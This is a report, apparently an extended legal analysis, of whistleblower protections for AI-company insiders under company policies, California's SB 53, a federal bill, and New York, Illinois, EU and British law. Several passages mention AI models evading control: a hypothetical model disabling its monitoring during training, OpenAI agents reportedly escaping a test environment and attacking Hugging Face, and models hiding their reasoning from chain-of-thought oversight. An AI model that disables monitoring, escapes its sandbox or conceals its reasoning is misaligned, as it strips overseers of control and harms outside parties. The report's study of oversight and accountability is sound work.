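The engineer would do better if Compliance treated the run as misconduct, a category that includes intentional violations of OpenAI's policies on safe AI development. That would lead to a formal investigation, starting with a check for conflicts of interest, and OpenAI may notify the board's audit committee. But the engineer would have to show that the pause was a company policy and not just something an executive said in public.

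At Anthropic, the report would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the president if it was about that officer. AIWI's account describes no further step if both had approved the run. The channel also covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it might not cover a breach of a separate promise, such as the delay to pretraining that Dario Amodei announced in November 2026.

The survey also asked whether each company's policy covers misleading communications and discrepancies between public claims and internal practices, which would include a secret breach of a public pause. Anthropic and Google said their policies did. OpenAI did not select this option, and xAI selected only violations of law, so an xAI engineer who reported a broken promise would have no protection under the company's own policy.

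Reporting internally can be dangerous even when the channel works as described. AIWI notes that three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had first raised their concerns inside the company, but so had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. These are different groups, so the figures do not measure how much internal reporting raises the risk of retaliation. They do suggest that it raises the risk, and a company can hardly retaliate against someone it has not identified. The US Supreme Court has also ruled that the retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, do not protect someone who reports internally but not to the SEC. The signatories accept that employees should go to the company first once a good process exists, but an employee who does so may give up this protection if the process doesn't include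 a regulator.

### Promises that a company can take back

Companies can usually rewrite their own reporting policies. OpenAI improved its policy in 2026 but could remove the improvements just as easily, except where a law such as California's SB 53 requires an internal channel. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. A company planning to secretly break a pause would have an obvious motive to weaken its whistleblowing policy too.

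Employees would also struggle to enforce such a policy in court. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", which means the company can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. AIWI points out that an internal policy creates an enforceable right only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim it. OpenAI's policy contains no such binding language. If OpenAI dismissed the engineer after promising not to retaliate, the engineer would probably have to sue under a statute.

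Retaliation is hard to prove even with a statute. In January 2026, the month OpenAI published its expanded policy, it dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch weeks earlier. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Companies can also retaliate without dismissing anyone. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in which employees speak out and the company then dissolves their team in a reorganization, declaring its work everyone's responsibility.

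### Objections to a broad right to warn

The main objection to a broad right to warn is that it would also let secrets out. Bullock and Arnold, who favor legal protection, worry that a law without limits might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors. They therefore support protecting reports of "substantial and specific" dangers made to government officials or inside the company, but not disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. OpenAI (2026) similarly distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, and cites national security as a reason to forbid revealing them except where the law protects the disclosure.

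The signatories had accepted part of this in advance. Their third commitment protects trade secrets, and under the fourth, employees should try a confidential process first and publish no more than necessary. But the fourth commitment does not explicitly exempt trade secrets, and an employee who has already lost confidence in the company would decide what was necessary. This is a weakness for reports about dangerous model capabilities, where the evidence may itself be hazardous. It matters less for a hidden training run, which the engineer can report without revealing the method.

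An employee could also raise a false alarm. The signatories did not discuss this directly, but an independent organization with relevant expertise could filter out many mistakes before they reached the press. OpenAI says in its policy that people can disagree about safety in good faith and that it may not resolve every concern to the employee's satisfaction. That warning is reasonable for questions such as whether a safeguard is strong enough. But whether a company started a training run it had promised not to start is mostly a question of fact, which someone with access to the machines could settle.

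The critics' narrower alternative works only if the government is willing and able to act. Ganz and Koch want American law to protect public disclosure as well, at least when there is imminent and material danger to public health or safety. They overstate the case when they call such protection unprecedented in the United States, because federal law already protects many civil servants who give reporters unclassified evidence of wrongdoing. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had done so. Even the minimum that Ganz and Koch propose might not help the engineer, because a company could argue that a model still in training does not yet endanger anyone.

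## California's SB 53

In California, the engineer would have a statute to rely on as well as a company policy. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish safety rules and follow them. New sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state's Labor Code, which the bill added, forbid developers to silence or punish certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The definition of such a risk covers a model's "development" as well as its use, so a company could not dismiss a report merely because the model was still in training.

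### What SB 53 added to the older law

California already had a whistleblower law for employees in every industry, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It bars employers from retaliating against an employee who reports a suspected violation of federal, state or local law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that section 1102.5 does not cover contractors or protect reports of dangers that break no law. In a separate commentary, the institute argued that a new law for AI employees would be largely redundant unless it added something like protection for reports of danger to the public.

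SB 53 does add that, for some employees. It also creates new legal duties for employers, which gives every employee more violations to report. Large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 protects employees in any department who report a breach of these duties.

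| | Any employee, under section 1102.5 | Covered employee, under section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What they may report | A suspected violation of any law, including SB 53 | A suspected violation of SB 53's safety duties, or a danger from a catastrophic risk even if no law is broken |
| Who may receive it | Any government or law-enforcement agency; a superior; a colleague with authority to investigate | The Attorney General; a federal authority; a superior; another covered employee with authority to investigate |
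| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |

A covered employee has both sets of rights, since SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 intact. It is hard to tell who is covered, because the statute does not specify which jobs count as dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute thinks "covered employee" probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety. A broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of model weights is one kind of critical safety incident, while a narrow reading would include only the staff who deal with catastrophic risks. No court seems to have decided which reading is correct.

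Managers who wanted to hide a run could leave out the safety team, but they would still need the people who keep the chips running. The employees with the clearest right to report a danger under SB 53 are therefore the easiest to keep uninformed.

The list of recipients is also unclear in places. Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, argues in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) that "Attorney General" could mean California's or the federal one. The statute mostly settles this in favor of California's, because it requires the Attorney General to report to the state Legislature each year on what covered employees have disclosed. It is less clear whether a member of Congress qualifies, because the Legislature did not define "federal authority".

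### Fifty people or a billion dollars

To count as catastrophic, a risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must concern a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
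- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes several risks, including those from lawful activity of the federal government. It also does not count a fall in the value of equity as property damage. The San Francisco Public Press, in a December 2025 investigation of the law, took the equity rule to mean that a whistleblower could not recover such losses. The rule more naturally means that a fall in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion threshold. Cancelling an employee's vested equity to punish a protected report would still look like retaliation, which section 1107.1 forbids without listing its forms.

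The newspaper also misread the law's definitions when it reported that employees are protected only after harm has occurred, unless they correctly predict a catastrophe. Most of the critical safety incidents on the statute's list do require actual harm, but the list determines which employees are covered, namely those whose job is to deal with the risk of such incidents. Those employees may report a "specific and substantial danger", which can exist before anyone is hurt. They need only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, so they do not lose protection if they make an honest and well-founded mistake.

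The threshold is hard to apply, as critics say. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a particular risk would cause that much damage. The legal test is less demanding than that, but an employee who has to estimate whether 40 or 60 people might die has a good reason to keep quiet.

### The internal channel and the courts

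A large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Each month, it must update the person who made the report on the status of its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

These rules address part of the problem with OpenAI's own policy, under which the board might never receive a report about a run the chief executive had ordered. If a covered employee accuses the chief executive, the other directors should now hear of it within about three months, though the company could have finished the hidden run by then. An employee whose first monthly update is empty would do better to contact the Attorney General, who operates a whistleblower hotline, than to wait for the next board report.

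The Institute notes that nothing explicitly bars a company from trying to identify the person who made an anonymous report, and that this is easier if only a small group can use the channel. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but section 1107.1 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. An employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no protection under that section.

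If the company does retaliate, the employee can sue, and the law makes the case easier to win. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. If a company dismissed a safety researcher two weeks after a report and blamed poor performance, it would need more than a plausible complaint about the researcher's work, such as a record of the same problems from before the report.

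A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. The court must consider how the retaliation might frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, which matters most to someone whose wealth is mainly in shares.

Luskin objects that SB 53 does not specify back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, and that it permits arbitration agreements, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. However, the law's remedies add to those under other California laws. Luskin notes that employees can also sue for wrongful discharge if their dismissal violates public policy, without meeting SB 53's thresholds.

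### The hidden run in three versions

Legal protection for someone who reports the hidden training run depends mostly on where the company made its promise. In the table, the company is assumed to be a large frontier developer.

| Insider | Promise made only in a press statement | Promise written into the safety framework | The run itself poses a catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Protected if the company has also misled the public | Protected | Protected |
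| Infrastructure engineer | Protected if the company has also misled the public | Protected | Unsettled |
| Finance analyst | Protected if the company has also misled the public | Protected | Probably not |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Breaking a public promise does not by itself violate SB 53, but lying about having broken it might. Suppose the company sincerely announces on 1 March that it is pausing because its next model could escape human control, then changes its mind and starts the run on 1 April. On 1 May a spokesperson tells reporters that the pause is still in place. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which covers the March announcement. But the May statement was false and concerned how the company manages catastrophic risk, so from then on any employee would have reasonable cause to report a violation.

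The company could avoid this by saying nothing after March, or by giving a reason for the pause unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as cost. The employee might then turn to California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of that law. Whether secretly abandoning a safety promise is fraudulent under the law is unsettled, but the employee needs only reasonable cause to think it is.

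If the promise is in the company's framework, the run would violate state law, because a large frontier developer must comply with its own framework. The finance analyst would then have as much right to report it as the safety researcher. The framework is also public, so an employee could more easily recognize a breach by checking the exact limit against the number of chips in use.

The company could argue that the framework's wording allows the run, or it could rewrite the framework before starting. If it rewrote the framework, it would have 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could lawfully keep the change secret for about the first month of a three-month run. An engineer who reported the run during that month would be wrong about the violation but would probably still have had reasonable cause.

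The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run's 2.3 million chip-days would cost about $110 million, so a single penalty would add less than 1% to that cost. An employee's report would hurt the company mainly by exposing the run to the public, its investors or its rivals.

**A catastrophic risk.** In the last version the company has broken no rule, but the run is dangerous. A safety researcher who had seen the model disable its monitoring during training could report this to the Attorney General if the researcher had reasonable cause to think the model could cause harm on the scale the law requires. A general belief that more capable models are dangerous would probably not be "specific" enough. The infrastructure engineer might have seen the same logs, but would be protected only if a court counted the job as managing the risk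 of critical safety incidents. Otherwise the engineer would have to report a violation of law, such as a false public statement about the model's safety.

The Institute warns that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a report of danger if nobody has broken the law. SB 53 might therefore protect the person who reports the danger without stopping the run.

### Who and what the law leaves out

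Contractors are the largest group without protection, and according to the Public Press they often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The Institute thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. Outside evaluators, including embedded ones, cannot make that argument. SB 53 also does not cover employees whose contracts fall under another country's law, such as Google DeepMind's staff in London.

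Even if the danger is imminent, neither section protects disclosures to the press or to private groups, including the nonprofits that evaluate AI models. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, says he was told he had spoken too much to such nonprofits, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies punishing anyone for working with outside researchers.

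The single-incident requirement excludes harm that accumulates across incidents. If a model helped hundreds of separate criminals kill one person each, no incident would reach the threshold. The requirement is also poorly suited to a pause, because much of the damage from a secret breach would be indirect. Rivals who discovered the breach might resume their own training and cut corners to catch up. That could be the most dangerous consequence of the hidden run, but an employee could not report it as a catastrophic risk because it would not be an incident involving the company's model.

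SB 53 left the state's maximum fine for retaliating against a whistleblower at $10,000 per violation. Even the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer takes in that much about every ten minutes. The Institute thinks whistleblower lawsuits are more likely to deter retaliation, but they depend on employees being willing to spend years in court.

### How the bill narrowed

Early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The Public Press found that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final vote, replaced dozens of lines and introduced the definition of "covered employee". Other late changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for outside audits.

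The best explanation for the changes to the whistleblower provisions comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill. He said that AI companies had pressed its author, state senator Scott Wiener, to consider the harm to their business and reputation if insiders revealed proprietary information. Wiener said he could not remember the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. Opponents objected strongly to the early provisions in letters kept in a legislative archive. Wiener's staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which later endorsed the bill. No public document shows who asked for which change.

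Gandhi defends the result as a balance. He argues that if too many people could claim protection, more of them would misuse it, and that companies need to protect their trade secrets. This argument better supports restricting who may receive a report than who may make one. SB 53 protects only disclosures to government and inside the company, and it exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public-records law. A contractor's confidential report to the Attorney General would put few trade secrets at risk.

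The political argument for the compromise is stronger. In 2024 Wiener passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have protected contractors and advisers and covered any risk of serious harm. Newsom vetoed it after 165 opponents from the industry's side lobbied against it. A narrow law that the governor will sign protects more people than a vetoed bill. SB 53 is also less narrow than critics suggest, because under Section 1102.5 every employee can report a violation of the new safety duties. Still, Wiener may have been able to get more. In June 2025, three months before the amendments, an expert panel that Newsom had convened recommended protecting all employees and contractors.

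### Which companies are covered, and what has happened since January 2026

California does not seem to publish a list of covered companies. In January 2026 the Institute counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count is out of date. SpaceX has since taken over xAI, and the law adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own, so xAI almost certainly counts as large. Anthropic published a framework to comply with SB 53 in December 2025. Google and Meta are far above the revenue threshold, and their newest models probably exceed the computing threshold, which includes fine-tuning and later training as well as the original run. A company that had never trained a model above the computing threshold would become a frontier developer the day it started a hidden run of that size.

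The first public accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". An employee who reported a hidden run as a breach of the framework could expect the same reply.

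In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. Most incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it passed, asked California to strengthen it. Its proposals included monitoring models during training for attacks on outsiders, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such monitoring would create more records for insiders to cite, but it would not protect insiders who cited them.

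Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the attack in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office bases its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and does not name SB 53 among the statutes on the title page. The office accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its testing. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

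The suit could still help future whistleblowers. If a court agrees that misleading the public about AI safety violates the Unfair Competition Law, an employee would have a much stronger basis for reporting that their company had secretly broken a promise it made in the press. A win on the public nuisance claim would also suggest that the Attorney General can act against dangerous development without proving a breach of SB 53.

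The investigation also shows why the state needs insiders. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, even after telling the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. Section 1102.5 would protect an OpenAI employee who did so with reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law.

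As of early December 2026, no whistleblower lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 seems to be public. Employees may have sent the state confidential reports. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymized information about covered employees' reports each year.

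## The federal bill and the rules in New York, the European Union and Britain

SB 53 does little for an engineer who works in New York or Paris, and American federal law does not fill the gap. No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI. Congress has instead protected them one industry at a time. Railroad workers and food-packing employees who report safety violations have a federal remedy, but AI researchers have no equivalent.

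### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), numbered S.1792, would create one. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. A companion bill, H.R.3460, reached the House the same day, according to AIP's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*. The bill would forbid employers to dismiss, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish current and former employees and independent contractors for reporting what they reasonably believe to be either of two things:

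- An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
- An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire AI that is at least as capable as the state of the art.

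The federal bill would protect insiders who report to a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to stop the misconduct. It would not protect disclosures to journalists or nonprofits.

The federal bill is broader than SB 53. It would protect insiders whatever their job title, and the danger they report would not have to threaten 50 people or $1 billion in property. It would also cover reports of violations by other companies, so a cloud company apparently could not punish a technician for reporting a customer's hidden training run.

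But the run would first have to count as an AI violation. Breaking a voluntary pause is usually legal, so unless the company had also lied about it, the engineer would have to argue that the run posed a specific danger. If Congress required the pause by law, any employee or contractor could report a breach.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. As under SB 53, the employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and damages, including legal fees. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not use an arbitration agreement to keep the case out of court.

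Under the federal bill, an employee would have to file a complaint with the Labor Department before suing. The complaint would follow the procedure that Congress wrote for airline workers, which allows only 90 days. The six-year limit described in Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) applies to lawsuits. An engineer who spent four months deciding whether to fight a dismissal could therefore be too late.

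### Gaps in the bill

The AI Whistleblower Initiative supports the bill but wants to amend it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". Federal employees can already report a substantial and specific danger without showing anything about the response to it. Under the bill, an AI company could point to any response, however superficial, as a defense, so the managers of a hidden run could commission a two-page risk review and claim that they had responded. The paper somewhat overstates the problem by calling it a double burden of evidence, because the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the bill does not define an appropriate response, so a lawyer could not tell the employee in advance what a court would accept.

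The bill also covers only violations of federal law, while most rules written specifically for frontier AI are state laws. A California employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would still have state protection, but a colleague in a state with weaker laws might have none.

The bill also leaves a gap for outside evaluators, many of whom test models under unpaid partnerships. It would apparently stop METR, the evaluation nonprofit, from punishing its own employee for reporting an AI company to the government. But the AI company could still end that employee's access, because it does not pay them and so is not their employer. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

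The bill does not mention equity. Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and 44% to 57% of it is equity. Double pay for a lost year would be $480,000 to $620,000 if a court counted only the cash, and $1.1 million if it counted everything. Gitau and colleagues think employees could probably recover vested equity, but courts have not settled how to treat shares that an employee would have earned later.

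Many researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so if they are fired they can also lose the right to stay. Gitau and colleagues propose giving whistleblowers work authorization and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending. This would help as soon as an employee lost their status, whereas back pay might arrive years after they had left the country.

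The Initiative's researchers have given mixed advice on protecting whistleblowers who go to the press. Gitau and colleagues recommend protecting public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, unless it involves classified information. But two of those colleagues, Ganz and Koch, decided against recommending such protection in their guide the same month because they considered it unprecedented in the United States.

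The bill would also leave insiders unsure whom to approach. LawAI recommends a hotline or a designated government office for AI reports, but the bill creates neither. Congress cannot readily send someone to inspect the machines, and the Attorney General might lack staff who can interpret a training log.

The bill protects "any lawful act" of reporting and does not mention classified information, so an insider who gave classified information to someone not authorized to receive it would probably have no protection.

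### Status and the threat to state laws

In 2025, 22 groups urged the chair of the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Grassley could reintroduce it, but he would be in the minority because Democrats won both chambers in November.

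Congress could weaken existing state protections. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on how developers build AI models. The override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said the draft would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act.

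The draft's federal rules would have been tougher in some respects. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports fines of up to $1 million a day, so a violation lasting as long as a three-month hidden run could have cost about $90 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The effect on insiders would depend on which part of state law Congress displaced. California's general statute protects employees who report violations of federal as well as state law, so replacing state safety duties with federal ones might weaken their protection only slightly. SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law is more vulnerable, because a court might consider it part of a law on model development. If that protection ended before the federal bill passed, a safety researcher who reported a lawful but dangerous run would lose their clearest protection.

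This now looks less likely. Trahan's reworked version of the FRONTIER Act would override only less stringent state laws, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the agencies would have to win in court or pressure states by withholding funds.

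### New York and Illinois

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, the state's general whistleblower law, protects employees, former employees and individual contractors in every industry who report a practice they reasonably believe violates the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. SB 53 gives this protection only to covered employees. Section 740 sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Ganz and Koch recommend this standard as a model for AI legislation.

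Employees can report to a supervisor or a public body, including a legislature. They must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, but not if they reasonably expect the employer to destroy or conceal evidence. An engineer could reasonably expect this if managers had already given a training run a false name.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, seems to contain no whistleblower terms of its own, but it should still help insiders. From 1 January 2027, it requires large developers to publish their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents. An employee in New York who reports a violation of these duties could rely on section 740.

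In 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked workers who knew of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal, according to a law-firm summary published by Mondaq. Her alert gave workers no new rights, but it directed them to an office that can investigate and sue. The law firm warned companies that punishing anyone who filed a complaint would carry significant legal risk. New York law also bans deceptive business practices, so James might be able to act against a company that kept publicizing a pause it had secretly ended.

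Illinois protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, and LawAI notes that they need only believe in good faith that the danger exists. The same law covers reports of legal violations, so it would protect employees who reported a breach of any duty in SB 315, the state's frontier AI measure, even if the clause imposing the duty did not mention whistleblowers. But state employment laws generally protect people who work in the state, and most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California.

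### The European Union

The EU protects a wider range of people. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of its AI Act has applied the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the act. The directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through their work, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. An embedded evaluator would therefore have a much stronger claim than under American law.

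Whistleblowers can go to the authorities without first telling the company. If they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach, the company cannot hold them liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement. If the company then punishes them, the court presumes it was retaliation unless the company proves otherwise.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, launched a reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can use it anonymously in any official EU language and receive replies through a secure inbox, so investigators can ask follow-up questions without learning their names. This is useful when an engineer has seen only part of a project.

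The AI Act does not pause AI development, so an insider would have to identify some other violation. The best candidate is a company's duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the size of the hidden run in the example. A secret run intended to produce a model for the European market would therefore probably break the law. But the act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a company could argue that it never planned to release the model.

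If the Commission found a violation, it could fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

The directive also protects insiders who go to the press, but normally only if they have reported to the authorities and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They can also do so if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because officials are involved in the breach.

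This protection depends on national law and on where the insider works. Several countries adopted the directive late, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay. A court in Paris can order a French subsidiary to compensate an employee, but it would struggle to protect someone in San Francisco who used the AI Office's tool.

Neither law covers much of what happens in state programs. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, and the directive does not affect national rules on classified information. If an EU government broke a pause in a military laboratory, an engineer there could not rely on Article 87. A company that sold the same model to the army and the public would still have to comply with the act.

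### Britain

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 amended British employment law to protect workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing. One section it added, 43J, overrides gag clauses. Compensation has no upper limit, but a dismissed employee wins only if the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal, which is harder to prove than the American test that it was a "contributing factor". Workers can report to regulators on a government list about the matters assigned to each, but none of these regulators seems to be responsible for frontier AI.

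Under section 43B, a disclosure does not qualify for protection if making it is a crime. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials and government contractors to reveal defense information without authority if doing so causes damage, and its definition of defense includes weapons research. For members of the intelligence services, any unauthorized disclosure about their intelligence work is a crime, whether or not it causes damage. The maximum sentence for either offense is two years in prison. Giving protected information to a foreign power can carry a life sentence under the National Security Act 2023.

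An insider cannot defend against a charge under the 1989 act by showing that the disclosure served the public. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected that defense in the case of David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5. The judges reasoned that he could have raised his concerns with certain officials or asked for permission to publish. Those options would help an insider little if the same officials had approved the secret program. Parliament has also excluded the armed forces and intelligence agency staff from the whistleblower rules.

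The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind Britain and every EU member, offers whistleblowers some hope of protection. In 2013 it ruled that Romania had violated the free-speech rights of Constantin Bucur, an intelligence officer convicted after exposing illegal wiretapping. The court weighed the public interest in his information against the damage to the intelligence service. But the judgment came almost 17 years after Bucur spoke out in 1996.

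The five regimes differ most in how they treat reports of danger and state secrets:

| Regime | Who | What | To whom | Remedy | State secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal bill, not yet law | Employees and contractors, current or former | Violations of federal law; security lapses; dangers the company has not properly addressed | Regulators, police, Congress, managers | Job back, double lost pay, damages | Protects only lawful disclosures |
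| New York, section 740 | Employees and individual contractors, current or former | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Managers and public bodies | Job back, lost pay, punitive damages for willful retaliation | Federal secrecy law still applies |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Managers and public bodies | Job back, lost pay, damages | Federal secrecy law still applies |
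| European Union, Article 87 | Anyone who learns of a breach through work | Violations of the AI Act | Company, authorities, and the public under certain conditions | Set by national law; employer must disprove retaliation | National secrecy law still applies; AI Act exempts purely military and national-security systems |
| Britain, Employment Rights Act | Workers, including many contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, dangers to health and safety, and other listed wrongs | Employer or regulator; the press under stricter tests | Uncapped compensation | No protection if the disclosure is a crime; armed forces and intelligence staff excluded |

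## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

None of the American laws seems to protect an AI company employee who confides in a private safety organization. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after investigating how they had handled sensitive information. No one has said that the case involved a hidden training run, but it shows what can happen to insiders who talk to outside experts.

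### The leak inquiry

Before answering, many models write out working notes, called a chain of thought, which people can read for signs of deception. Developers could build more capable models that do more of their reasoning internally and write less of it down. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper urging companies to preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning.

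In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to a Wall Street Journal reconstruction of the case carried by Hindustan Times. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that hide the notes from people, pausing one kind of AI development. Balesni says OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

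Korbak also had a reason to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had let METR, the evaluation nonprofit, investigate its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, and put Korbak on the team working with METR. METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help read the logs. Korbak says the two communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous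 meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

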